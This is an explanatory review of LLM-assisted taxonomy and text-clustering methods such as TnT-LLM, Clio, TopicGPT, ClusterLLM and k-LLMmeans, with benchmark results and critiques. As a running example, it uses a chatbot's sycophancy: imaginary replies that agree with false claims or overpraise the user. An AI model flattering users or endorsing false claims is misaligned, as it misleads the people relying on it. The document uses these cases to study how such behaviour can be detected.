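Accuracy alone can be misleading. The decision trees were nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on intent, but their macro F1 was about 10 points lower. Macro F1 gives every category equal weight, so the trees probably did badly on the less common intents. A lightweight classifier learns a category only from its training examples. With 60% of the sample used for training, a category that applies to one conversation in 1,000 would have only about 29 examples.

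About half of the conversations in the corpus weren't in English. To cover these, the researchers measured how often the classifiers agreed with GPT-4 on about 10,000 conversations. Logistic regression on ada2 matched GPT-4's intent label for 76.3% of the English conversations and 72.5% of the others, compared with 74.5% and 61.9% on Instructor-XL. So two embeddings that perform about equally well in English can differ by more than 10 points in other languages. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which may itself be wrong more often in some languages.

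### What the embeddings contribute

The classifier uses the same ada2 embeddings that Wan and colleagues clustered with k-means. The clusters matched the subjects of the conversations fairly well but did not capture intent. Yet logistic regression on these embeddings assigned intents about as accurately as GPT-4. So embeddings that are too weak to define the categories can still be good enough for assigning texts to them once they have been defined another way.

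The imaginary two-dimensional embedding from the first section shows how this is possible. K-means split the replies by subject because the subjects lay further apart than the behaviours. But if a model has labelled some replies as sycophantic and others as refusals, a classifier trained on those labels can learn to ignore the subject coordinate and draw the boundary halfway along the behaviour coordinate, which sorts every reply correctly. The linear probe that Luo and Chatziafratis trained on news articles worked in the same way.

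This makes it sensible for TnT-LLM to have the language model define the categories and use the embedding only to separate them. The approach works only if the embedding contains the relevant distinction. The ada2 embedding did for intent in English, but this doesn't show that it would for sycophancy. Recognising that a reply accepts a false claim, for example, requires information that the claim is false, which an embedding might not represent. An analyst can check whether the embedding contains a distinction by having people label a few hundred texts, as the researchers did here.

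### TnT-LLM in use

Microsoft Research's *Semantic Telemetry* project used the method on a much larger scale, applying a taxonomy built this way to five million anonymised Copilot in Bing chats from August and September 2024. Technology was the most common topic, at 21% of chats. Microsoft Research describes labelling the chats by prompting a language model with the taxonomy, which suggests that the trained classifier is an optional way to make labelling cheaper. The project also rated the complexity of users' tasks, but it took those categories from an established taxonomy of learning objectives.

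People may also want more control over the categories than a light edit gives them. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, merged two sets of categories. TnT-LLM had found one set in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and product managers provided the other to keep the taxonomy relevant to the product.

### TopicGPT and LLooM

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), from the same period, builds categories somewhat differently, processing one text at a time. The user supplies a couple of example topics, and GPT-4 either places each text under an existing topic or adds a new one. The list only grows at this stage, so afterwards the model merges near-duplicates and the system removes topics that came up too rarely. On summaries of bills from the US Congress, this pruning reduced 79 topics to 24. It also removed "Culture", a real category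 that applied to only 23 of the 32,661 bills, so pruning is risky when the rare categories are the interesting ones.

Pham and colleagues object to the selection step in GoalEx because it favours sets of descriptions in which about one description fits each text. The step may therefore discard topics that differ in meaning but often occur together. For example, it could discard either accepting false claims or overpraising if the same replies tend to do both. TopicGPT avoids this problem by merging topics only when their meanings are close.

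*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) describes LLooM, which uses embeddings partway through. A model reduces each text to short bullet points, and a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings of these points. GPT-4 is then prompted to find patterns that some members of each group share, so it doesn't have to find one label for the whole group. For each pattern, it writes a name and a question that can test any new text. A model then applies every question to every text.

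If the user wants another round, LLooM processes again the texts that match no concept or only generic ones, which are concepts that fit at least half the texts. It would therefore process a reply again if the reply matched only the generic concept "is polite", whereas Propose-Assign-Select would count that reply as covered.

### Later changes to the update step

Two methods from 2026 address problems that the gradient-descent analogy obscures. One of them, *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026), adds the missing numerical scores. The system, built at Amazon for customer feedback, scores each taxonomy on how distinct its topics are, how much of the corpus they cover, and how specific they are. If a score is below its threshold, the system regroups the material more coarsely or more finely and tries again, usually reaching all three thresholds within one to three iterations. Without this refinement,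 average coverage fell from 77.9% to 70.3%. However, all three scores depend on distances between embeddings. If the embedding mostly reflects topic, a taxonomy of topics could score well even when the user asked about behaviour.

*EvoTaxo* (Li, Ma and Ye, 2026) instead makes it harder for a few texts to change the taxonomy. It processes social media posts in date order. A model assigns each post to an existing category, skips it, or drafts an edit to the taxonomy, such as adding a sub-category. The system saves these edits until the end of a time window, such as a month or a year. It then embeds the edits and clusters them twice, once by meaning alone and once by meaning and date together, so that a short burst of similar edits can also form a cluster. Each cluster must contain at least ten edits. A model reviews each cluster and rewrites the edits it supports, and a final prompt resolves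 conflicts before the taxonomy changes. Each category also has a definition with notes on what belongs in it and what doesn't.

EvoTaxo and TnT-LLM each used GPT-4o-mini to produce a taxonomy of 25 categories from 15,846 posts in a Reddit community about opiates. A separate model found no suitable category for 22% of the posts in EvoTaxo's taxonomy and 29% in TnT-LLM's. EvoTaxo used 35 million tokens, while TnT-LLM used 61 million. For a community about immigration raids, the shares of posts without a suitable category were closer, at 23% for EvoTaxo and 26% for TnT-LLM, even though EvoTaxo had 32 categories and TnT-LLM had only 10.

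TnT-LLM's coverage was far better in the original experiment, where fewer than 0.5% of conversations ended up under "Other". The texts and the model that decided what fitted were both different, so a coverage figure from one corpus is a poor guide to coverage on another. EvoTaxo's results also come from its own designers and cover only two communities, but they give some support to waiting for evidence to accumulate before changing a taxonomy. When Li and colleagues removed the final check for conflicts, the taxonomy on opiates grew from 25 categories to 70, and its sibling categories became less coherent.

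## How does Clio combine written descriptions with embeddings?

Clio and TnT-LLM both use language models to sort a company's chatbot conversations into categories described in plain English. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude, groups the conversations first and then describes the groups, whereas TnT-LLM writes its categories before sorting the corpus. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) doesn't make this distinction, and lists TnT-LLM among systems that group conversations and then summarise the groups.

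Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, three outside research groups used it for their own studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists them as a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 2024 version ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

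### From conversations to named groups

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude 3 Haiku reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer is in English whatever the language of the conversation, has at most two sentences, and leaves out names and other identifying details. This step accounts for most of the estimated $49 cost of processing 100,000 conversations.

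The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 then converts each answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. As in TnT-LLM, anything missing from the summary can't affect the groups.

There may be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because they would help people work out how much coordinated abuse could go on before it formed its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues think that conversations vary continuously and that k-means finds neighbourhoods within this continuum, and they don't claim that the clusters are natural kinds. If they are right, the border between two adjacent clusters is partly arbitrary. Two clusters may also describe the same thing, since k-means has no equivalent of the overlap penalty in Propose-Assign-Select.

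Claude 3.5 Sonnet is given 100 summaries for each cluster and prompted to write a two-sentence description and a short name. Fifty of the summaries are a random sample from the cluster, and the other 50 are the summaries closest to its centre that k-means put elsewhere. The description and name should fit the first set and distinguish it from the second. This resembles the D5 task of describing how two collections differ, but Clio doesn't test the description against the texts, as D5 does. K-means puts each conversation in the cluster whose mean is nearest to the conversation's vector, and it stays there even if the description doesn't fit it. An analyst can estimate how often this happens by running an assigner on a sample from each cluster.

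### Where Clio proposes and assigns

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in levels. This stage does work by proposing and assigning, but what it sorts are clusters, not conversations. To build each new level, Clio takes these steps:

1. It embeds the name and description of every cluster in the level below.
2. It runs k-means on these vectors to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, because the full list may not fit into one prompt.
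3. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, using the clusters inside it and the nearest ones outside.
4. Claude merges similar proposals from different neighbourhoods.
5. Claude assigns each cluster to the broader category that fits it best. The categories are in random order, so that their position doesn't bias the choice.
6. Claude renames each broader category to suit the clusters it received.

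Proposing therefore happens in step 3 and assigning in step 5. The target size $n_l$ of each level follows from the number of base clusters, the number of top categories and the number of levels $L$:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 0.1$, so the middle level has about 100 categories. The prompts allow Claude to create up to 50% more or fewer categories than the target.

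Even here, Clio differs from Propose-Assign-Select. It has no selection step that scores sets of categories, and Claude must choose a parent for every cluster even if none fits well. In step 6, Clio also revises each description to fit its members, whereas Propose-Assign-Select keeps the description fixed and uses it to choose the members.

Claude assigns whole clusters to broader categories, so each conversation inherits its categories from its cluster. In one WildChat example, a user asks why a crew in an online game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online. The base cluster is about advice on competitive gaming, which fits. The next category up adds the business side of sport. The top category, which Claude never compares with the question itself, is about creating and analysing media and entertainment, and it describes the question poorly.

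Clio applies written criteria to individual conversations in two other places. An optional screener checks each conversation against a yes-or-no question, such as whether it relates to US politics, and discards those that don't qualify before clustering. A model can also rate each conversation on a written scale, such as how concerning it is from 1 to 5. The ratings don't affect the clusters, but Clio can use them to colour its map of the clusters. An analyst could cluster conversations by task and then use the ratings to see in which tasks the chatbot most often flatters the user. This only works for behaviours the analyst has already thought of.

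### How the facet question sets the goal

The embedding model receives no instruction, so the user's goal has to be expressed in the facet question. Peng and colleagues used the same principle when they embedded the answer to a question instead of the text. For example, if users often dispute what a chatbot tells them, clustering the answers to "What is the topic?" would group the disputes by subject, while clustering the answers to "How did the assistant respond to disagreement?" would separate the cases where the assistant gave in from those where it didn't.

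For the six chatbot replies from the first section, two facet questions might produce these answers:

| Reply | What is the topic? | How did the assistant treat the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flu) | Treating flu | Agreed with a false claim |
| 2 (Waterloo) | Napoleonic history | Agreed with a false claim |
| 3 (Python list) | Python programming | Agreed with a false claim and overpraised the user |
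| 4 (poem) | Poetry | Overpraised the user's work |
| 5 (dose) | Doses of medicine | Declined to help |
| 6 (script) | Programming | Declined to help |

Real answers would be less tidy. The model might write that the assistant "agreed that antibiotics cure flu", and the words about flu would move the vector back towards the other medical reply. In the imaginary two-dimensional embedding, the subjects were 10 units apart and the behaviours 2 units apart. If the facet answers reduce the distance between subjects to 3 units, the squared distances total 4 for the grouping by subject and 9 for the grouping by behaviour, so k-means still groups by subject. If they reduce it to 1 unit, the totals are 4 and 1, and k-means groups by behaviour. So the answers can mention the subject, as long as it affects the embedding less than the behaviour does.

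Clustering the chatbot's behaviour would also require editing Clio's standard prompt, which tells the model to avoid mentioning the chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues suggest the user's prompting style as a possible facet, but they list only the user's request and the task as facets for their own clusters. Their paper therefore has little evidence on how well Clio clusters the chatbot's behaviour.

### The reconstruction test

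To test the pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues generated conversations with known categories. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and questions of theology and philosophy. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful generated narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote user prompts for these and extended each prompt into a conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages.

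Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without using the list of 20 topics. The researchers then supplied the topics as the next level of the hierarchy, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. The assigned topic was correct for 94% of the conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

The test shows that the summaries and embeddings preserve these topics well enough for most clusters to contain only one topic, and that Claude can match such clusters to topics on a list. It doesn't show that Claude would have proposed the same 20 topics. The score also depends on the number of clusters, because smaller clusters are more likely to contain a single topic. With one conversation per cluster, Claude would classify every conversation separately and k-means would contribute nothing. Conversations that Claude wrote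 to fit a topic are also probably easier to sort than real ones.

When Clio built the upper levels without the list, Tamkin and colleagues compared its categories with the original topics by eye. Clio put most questions about software development in a software development category. But it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which they acknowledge is not a coherent group.

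Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or inappropriate topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the generated conversations, and to some overlap between topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. They also checked the stages separately on real conversations and found the summaries and cluster titles about 96 to 97% accurate.

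Both synthetic sets define their categories by what the user asks about, so a conversation about making drugs counts as correctly sorted whether Claude gave instructions or refused. The 94% is evidence that Clio recovers known topics, but it does not directly show whether Clio could recover sycophancy or other behaviours. Testing that would require conversations on the same subjects with different kinds of reply, and a facet question about the replies.

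### Adding key phrases before clustering

Other hybrids also group texts by the distances between vectors, but use the language model at a different point. The method most similar to Clio is from *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering* (Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to write key phrases for each text. The prompt gives the purpose, such as clustering banking questions by intent, and includes four examples. The method embeds the key phrases and appends their vector to the vector of the original text.

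Clio replaces the text with a summary, whereas this method keeps both. When two vectors are joined in this way, their squared distances add up:

$$d^2 = d_{\text{text}}^2 + d_{\text{phrases}}^2.$$

The similarities in the original embedding therefore still count in full. Suppose the subjects are 10 units apart in the text vectors and the behaviours are 2 units apart. Key phrases that reflect only behaviour would have to put the behaviours more than 9.8 units apart before k-means would group by behaviour. However, keeping the text reduces the damage from a poor set of key phrases.

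Key phrases produced small, inconsistent gains with k-means. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.0% on tweets, barely changed on banking questions, and fell from 80.9% to 79.4% on requests to a digital assistant. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction of an improvement over k-means on every metric and dataset. Key phrases helped more with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. Accuracy on tweets rose from 57.5% to 69.8% with that method.

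Viswanathan and colleagues also tried using GPT-3.5 to correct mistakes after clustering. It reviewed the 500 banking questions whose clusters were least certain and moved 108 of them, but only 42% of the moves were right. GPT-3.5 was usually accurate on other pairs of texts, so the texts that are hard to cluster with k-means seem to have been hard for GPT-3.5 as well.

### Retraining the embedding model

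*ClusterLLM* (Zhang, Wang and Shang, 2023) uses a language model's judgments to change the embedding model. Given three texts, A, B and C, GPT-3.5 judges whether B or C is more like A in some respect, such as emotion. Training then moves A's embedding closer to that of the chosen text and further from the other. If the user cares about how a chatbot treats people, A might be the reply about flu, B the refusal to recommend a dose, and C the reply about Waterloo. GPT-3.5 should choose C, and training on that choice would make the embedding rely less on the medical subject that A and B share.

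The method uses 1,024 of these triplets however large the corpus is, so it has to choose them well. It starts with texts that lie between clusters. For each text, it estimates the probability $p_k$ of belonging to each of the nearest clusters, and computes the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

With two clusters, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and about 0.20 if one has a probability of 95%. The texts with the highest entropy serve as A, and B and C come from two of the clusters closest to A. Training on random triplets instead made the average accuracy worse than no training.

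Across 14 datasets, average k-means accuracy rose from 49.9% with the original INSTRUCTOR model to 53.1% after training, and to 54.0% after a second round. Part of this improvement came from the training procedure, since accuracy reached 51.4% when Zhang and colleagues trained INSTRUCTOR on the same triplets using its own distances as the answers. GPT-3.5's judgments therefore account for about half of the gain in the first round.

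The method also depends on the original embedding to select the triplets. If that embedding mostly reflects subject, the clusters nearest to the flu reply will probably all be medical, so the Waterloo reply may never appear as a choice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They also found no improvement on two of the three datasets whose categories are broad domains.

ClusterLLM's second stage chooses the number of clusters, which the user must specify for k-means and Propose-Assign-Select. The user marks a few pairs of texts as belonging together or not, and GPT-3.5 judges further pairs in the same way. ClusterLLM builds a hierarchy by merging clusters one pair at a time, then picks the level that agrees best with these judgments. On a dataset with 102 intents within 11 domains, it chose 92 clusters for intents and 18 for domains when given example pairs for each goal. A standard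 statistical criterion gave 69 and 64, so it hardly distinguished between the two goals.

### Summaries as cluster centres

Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, uses the model during k-means. His algorithm, k-LLMmeans, usually recomputes each cluster's centre as the mean of its vectors. At regular intervals, though, a language model reads a sample of the cluster's texts and writes a summary, and the embedding of this summary becomes the new centre:

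$$\mu_j = \text{Embedding}(\text{summary of a sample from } C_j).$$

For banking questions, the summary is a single question that represents the cluster. The most accurate version runs for 120 iterations, with five rounds of summaries based on ten texts per cluster. The last iterations are ordinary k-means.

If these last iterations converge, they end at a grouping where ordinary k-means could also have stopped, so the summaries can only change which of these groupings the algorithm reaches. In the two-dimensional example, k-means could stop at the grouping by behaviour, even though the grouping by subject has a much lower total. Each reply is 5 units from the mean of its own behaviour group and about 5.4 from the mean of the other, so no reply would move. Summaries about behaviour could in principle lead the algorithm to that grouping. But the model writes each summary from an existing cluster,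 and if that cluster is about medicine, the summary probably will be too.

K-means averaged 55.3% accuracy over five tasks, and k-LLMmeans with GPT-4o averaged 58.4%. Diaz-Rodriguez also tested a version without a language model, which summarises each cluster by extracting five representative sentences from it. That version averaged 57.6%, so most of the improvement came from occasionally replacing the centres, and GPT-4o's writing added less than a percentage point.

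The paper's comparison with ClusterLLM needs a correction. On the requests to a digital assistant, k-LLMmeans scored 76.0% with GPT-3.5 and the embedding model e5-large. The paper lists 83.8% for ClusterLLM with the same embeddings, but that figure matches the result Zhang and colleagues report with a different embedding model, INSTRUCTOR. Their result with e5-large is 80.5%, which is still higher than the k-LLMmeans score. On two other tasks with e5-large, k-LLMmeans scored higher than ClusterLLM, by 23.9% to 22.2% on emotions and by 63.3% to 58.6% on domains.

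The summaries also let an analyst follow a cluster as new texts arrive. On a question-and-answer site about AI, the summary of the cluster on image models shifted during 2021 from resisting adversarial attacks to handling unbalanced data. But a single summary can cover many topics, and one combined board games, semantic networks, formal logic and general intelligence. A question joins that cluster if its vector is closer to its centre than to any other cluster's, whether or not the summary describes the question.

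## Does stating a goal recover groups that embedding clustering misses?

Methods that write descriptions first and methods that cluster embeddings are about equally good at grouping texts by topic. For other goals, such as grouping by location, language or what a user is trying to do, the methods that write descriptions have usually done much better. But the clearest evidence dates from 2023, and embedding models have since become far better at following instructions.

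### Topics and locations

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested Propose-Assign-Select on texts with known labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo proposed the descriptions, and Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, assigned the texts. The researchers compared the results with k-means run separately on embeddings from E5, a general-purpose model that received no goal, and INSTRUCTOR, which received the goal as an instruction. They also ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method from 2003 that uses only word counts and treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words.

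The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over three runs. Every method received the correct number of groups.

| Corpus and goal | Groups | Random | LDA | E5 | INSTRUCTOR | Propose-Assign-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 4 | 27 | 53 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| DBpedia, topic | 14 | 11 | 51 | 72 | 82 | 71 |
| *New York Times*, topic | 9 | 14 | 51 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| *New York Times*, location | 10 | 13 | 40 | 55 | 54 | 76 |
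| Synthetic corpus, topic | 4 | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| Synthetic corpus, language | 4 | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Synthetic corpus, writing style | 4 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

Propose-Assign-Select is within three points of both embedding methods on the topics of the two news corpora, but 11 points behind INSTRUCTOR on DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries. In one DBpedia run that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, the method merged animals and plants into "biology" and wrote separate descriptions for rivers, lakes and mountains, which all belong to a single reference class, natural places. The scoring then had to pair "lakes" with animals and "rivers" with artists, for F1 scores of 3 and 0. The other 12 pairs average 81, compared with 70 for all 14. Wang and colleagues call the merger benign, but the result would not have helped a user who wanted to find the artists.

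The methods differ much more on location. Propose-Assign-Select scores 76, compared with 55 for E5 and 54 for INSTRUCTOR. Both embedding scores are far above the 13 for random assignment, so the embeddings reflect location to some extent. INSTRUCTOR received the goal and E5 didn't, but this made no visible difference to their scores. Location is an easy goal for a proposer, because each description only has to name a country.

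### A corpus with three groupings

Newspaper articles are an imperfect test of whether a method follows the stated goal, because topic and location may be correlated. If most of the articles from Iraq are about war, a method that groups by topic will put many of them together and partly recover the grouping by location.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a synthetic corpus in which every text has three properties, each with four possible values:

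- The topic is sport for health, a new anime, a technology company's research paper, or productivity.
- The style is that of a tweet, a screenplay, a rap or a poem.
- The language is English, French, German or Spanish.

There are 64 combinations, such as a French poem about sport, and 16 texts for each, which makes 1,024.

Because the properties are crossed, grouping the texts by one property scores no better than random assignment on another. For example, a perfect grouping by topic has 256 texts in each group, 64 in each language. Whichever language the scoring pairs with a group, precision and recall are both 64/256, so the macro F1 for language is exactly 25%. Random assignment scores slightly higher, at 27%, because its groups are uneven by chance and the pairing favours the largest overlaps. The texts also stay the same when the goal changes, so harder texts can't explain why a method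 succeeds on topic and fails on language.

On this corpus, LDA scores 83 for language and 28 for topic, while E5 scores 27 for language and 96 for topic. A French text shares few words with a German text on the same subject, so word counts separate the languages. E5's vectors mostly reflect subject, whatever the language. LDA's 83 shows that language is easy to detect, but INSTRUCTOR scores only 25 for language even with an instruction to represent it. A perfect grouping by topic would get the same score. Propose-Assign-Select scores 98 for topic and 97 for language, so its groups changed almost completely when the goal changed.

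But the way these texts were generated probably exaggerates the failure. GPT-4 wrote 40 short news paragraphs in English for each topic, and Claude v1.3 rewrote them in the required styles and languages. The 256 texts on a topic therefore come from at most 40 paragraphs, each in about six versions. A good embedding model should place translations and paraphrases close together, so clustering will tend to group these versions by content. Few real corpora contain so many versions of the same text. The gap of 21 points on the *Times* locations is probably a better guide to what a user would see than the gap of 70 points on language.

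Even a crude version of the method beats the embeddings on location and language, so the selection step isn't the main reason for its lead on these goals. When Wang and colleagues ran one round instead of five, the method scored 77 for location and 97 for language. When they replaced the integer program with a greedy rule, which adds descriptions to cover as many texts as possible, it scored 68 and 98. Repetition and careful selection do help to find a good set of topics, since the same changes reduced the score for *Times* topics from 70 to 48 and 55 respectively.

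### Writing style

No method recovered the four writing styles well. Propose-Assign-Select scored 31, four points above random assignment. In one run, GPT-3.5-Turbo described the styles as "health and wellness advice", "news article", "instructional text" and "artistic description". These mostly describe content, even though the prompt specified style. So a proposer can also describe topic instead of the requested property when that property is harder to put into words than country or language.

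With GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5-Turbo as assigner, the score rose 14 points to 45. The researchers changed both models at once, so the gain could come from better descriptions, better assignment or both. One description was about narrative or storytelling, and the scoring paired it with screenplays. Another was about rhymes and rhythm, which fits rap but also many poems. A third was about incorporating foreign languages, which is the wrong property. Of these goals, style is the closest to sycophancy, because both concern how a text is written more than what it is about.

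### Are the descriptions relevant to the goal?

Reference labels exist only for groupings that somebody has already made. To test the method on more open questions, Wang and colleagues collected 12 corpora and wrote a goal for each. One goal was to group arguments against spanking by type, and another was to group happy moments by whom people spent them with. This time, GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and Claude v1.3 assigned the texts.

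The evaluators saw two descriptions at a time, one from Propose-Assign-Select and one from another method, and chose the one more relevant to the goal or called it a tie, without knowing which method had produced which. LDA and k-means don't produce descriptions of their clusters, so the researchers used the D5 system to describe how each cluster differed from the rest of the corpus. This also made the descriptions similar in style.

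| Rival method | Propose-Assign-Select more relevant | Rival more relevant | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTOR with k-means | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| LDA | 51% | 13% | 36% |

Propose-Assign-Select won more often than it lost, but it usually tied with INSTRUCTOR. Some ties are to be expected, since the goal for two collections of headlines was simply to group them by topic. The researchers judged the results themselves because they thought the goals were too technical for crowdworkers. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but people who have worked on a method for months may still recognise its output. Two of the researchers evaluated the results independently and reached the same conclusion.

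### Intent in chatbot conversations

Wan and colleagues compared TnT-LLM with k-means on Bing Copilot conversations from 2023. For k-means, they clustered embeddings from ada2 and Instructor-XL, then had a language model summarise 200 conversations from each cluster and name and describe the cluster to suit the use case. Both approaches had to produce the same number of categories, and both results were the best of ten runs.

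Three of the paper's authors rated the results on 200 English conversations, without knowing which method had produced each category. To measure accuracy, they picked whether the assigned category or a random other one from the same taxonomy better fit the conversation. To measure relevance, they judged whether the category suited the use case. If the use case is user intent, for example, "Content Creation" is relevant but "History and Culture" is not.

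TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most of the comparisons. K-means clusters named by GPT-4 were about as accurate for domain as the categories from TnT-LLM with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the clusters failed to capture intent. Wan and colleagues think this is because a conversation's subject is easy to derive from an embedding, while intent takes more reasoning. TnT-LLM with GPT-3.5-Turbo also often produced categories that didn't fit the intent instruction, so writing the categories first didn't guarantee success.

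The human ratings are somewhat noisy. The average kappa between two raters was 0.48 for accuracy on both intent and domain, which is moderate agreement, and only 0.40 for the relevance of domain categories. GPT-4 also rated accuracy on a larger set of about 2,000 conversations in many languages, with similar results. It agreed with the majority of the human raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, but it had written some of the categories it was judging.

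A more basic problem is that the two approaches differ in their input as well as their method. TnT-LLM built its categories from summaries written for the use case, whereas k-means grouped embeddings of the conversations themselves. Because ada2 takes no instruction, the use case affected only the names that the language model gave the finished clusters. A cluster of conversations about cooking might already contain people looking for recipes, people checking facts and people who wanted a poem about food, and naming the cluster could not separate them. Clustering embeddings of the use-case summaries, roughly as Clio does, would have been a closer comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of TnT-LLM's advantage comes from the summaries and how much from writing the categories first.

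### Software faults with hidden causes

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a different kind of text in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (August 2026). They collected eight taxonomies that software-engineering researchers had built by hand, mostly of bugs and other faults, then used TnT-LLM and CLIMB to build new taxonomies from the same material. CLIMB runs k-means on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and language models name the clusters and combine them into broader categories. They ran both methods with five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

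Three language models rated every taxonomy from 1 to 5 on up to 12 criteria, such as whether the categories are clear and whether they overlap. In a check on all eight datasets, the models agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On average, TnT-LLM's taxonomies scored 0.02 points above the human ones, and CLIMB's scored 0.97 points below. CLIMB's categories were especially likely to overlap.

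CLIMB did nearly as well as TnT-LLM on reports about fairness software, where the categories are mostly topics named in the text. It did worse where the category is a cause that the reader has to infer. For example, one dataset consists of Dockerfiles (scripts that set up a software environment) that sometimes fail for no obvious reason. In one case, the log recorded that a connection to a server had timed out. The human taxonomy has a category for timeouts, and TnT-LLM produced one for network connectivity and timeout errors. CLIMB produced both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models that categorized the failures did not all assign this one to the same category.

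This matches the pattern in the Bing Copilot conversations, and the embedding model here is much newer. But only one of the eight datasets is clearly about topics, so the hidden-cause explanation is plausible and has not been well tested.

Nakashima and colleagues also measured how many of the human categories had a similarly worded counterpart in the new taxonomy. On the Dockerfiles, TnT-LLM scored 0.976 and CLIMB 0.806, while on the fairness reports they were close, at 0.825 and 0.806. The measure doesn't penalise extra categories, which favours TnT-LLM on one dataset about quantum software, where it produced an average of 307 categories and the human taxonomy has 92. Extra categories can't explain TnT-LLM's higher score on the Dockerfiles, where it produced slightly fewer categories than the humans.

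CLIMB came closer to the overall structure of the human taxonomy on six of the eight datasets, partly because the researchers set its number of clusters to the number of lowest-level human categories. They gave TnT-LLM the same target only as an instruction, which it didn't always follow.

The two methods had fairly similar quality scores with GPT-5.2 and differed more with weaker models such as Llama 4 Maverick, so the choice of method might matter less with better language models. However, the ratings cover only the written taxonomy, and a strong model may be able to write clear, distinct names for clusters that mix several causes. The study didn't check whether each text was placed in the category that the human researchers had given it, so it is weaker evidence about recovering groups than the GoalEx benchmarks.

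### Were the embeddings too weak?

These comparisons may be unfair to embedding clustering, because E5, ada2 and text-embedding-3-large were not given the goal. INSTRUCTOR was given the goal, but it still scored no better than E5 on location, language or style. A better embedding model might close the gap.

Better general-purpose embeddings don't seem to be enough. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested 25 set-ups, including four embedding models from 2025, on about 63,000 documents written by language models. As in the GoalEx corpus, the documents vary in several properties, and in the newer third these properties were chosen independently of one another. None of the embedding models received an instruction. Bommarito ran k-means and measured the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

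| Grouping | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.515 | 0.344 |
| Genre | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Register (such as casual or technical) | 0.068 | 0.011 |
| Geographic region | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Qwen3-Embedding, one of the 2025 models, had the best score for subject. RoBERTa, an older language model not trained on sentence similarity, had the best score for register, but that score was only 0.068, too low to be useful in practice. Subject may have been easier to recover than it would be in human writing, since 19% of the documents named their own subject class in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. But removing words that gave away the labels lowered the accuracy of subject classifiers by only about 3.4 points, so these words probably don't explain the large gap between subject and register.

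The embeddings do contain information about register. A classifier trained on labelled examples using EmbeddingGemma embeddings reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on the eight registers, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. But this information has too little effect on the distances between embeddings for k-means to find it. Luo and Chatziafratis found the same for location in the *Times* articles.

Embedding models that follow instructions are a more serious challenge to the 2023 result. Luo and Chatziafratis found that the small Qwen3-Embedding model follows instructions about emotion and intent almost perfectly. On the *Times* articles it scored 68.4, which is the harmonic mean of its V-measures for topic and location. Neither V-measure can exceed 100, so both must be at least 52.

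Luo and Chatziafratis also report clustering results for goals that depend on one marked part of a sentence, such as grouping sentences by the type of person, place or organisation that part names.

| Goal | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of relation | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Type of named entity | 42.7 | 58.1 |
| Type of event | 59.1 | 67.3 |

These are substantial gains on goals other than topic, from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The objection is therefore partly right, because INSTRUCTOR's failure on language and location was not a permanent limit of embeddings.

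It's less clear how well embeddings handle a goal that requires inference. Luo and Chatziafratis used a language model's attention to reweight words. With four of the five embedding models, this improved clustering by location two to six times as much for articles that named the country as for those that only implied it. Reweighting can't supply a fact that the embedding doesn't contain, such as which country a city is in. With the fifth model, Qwen3-Embedding, which is built on a language model, clustering improved about as much in both cases. That suggests newer embeddings may contain more of what a text implies, but location is much simpler to infer than the cause of a software fault.

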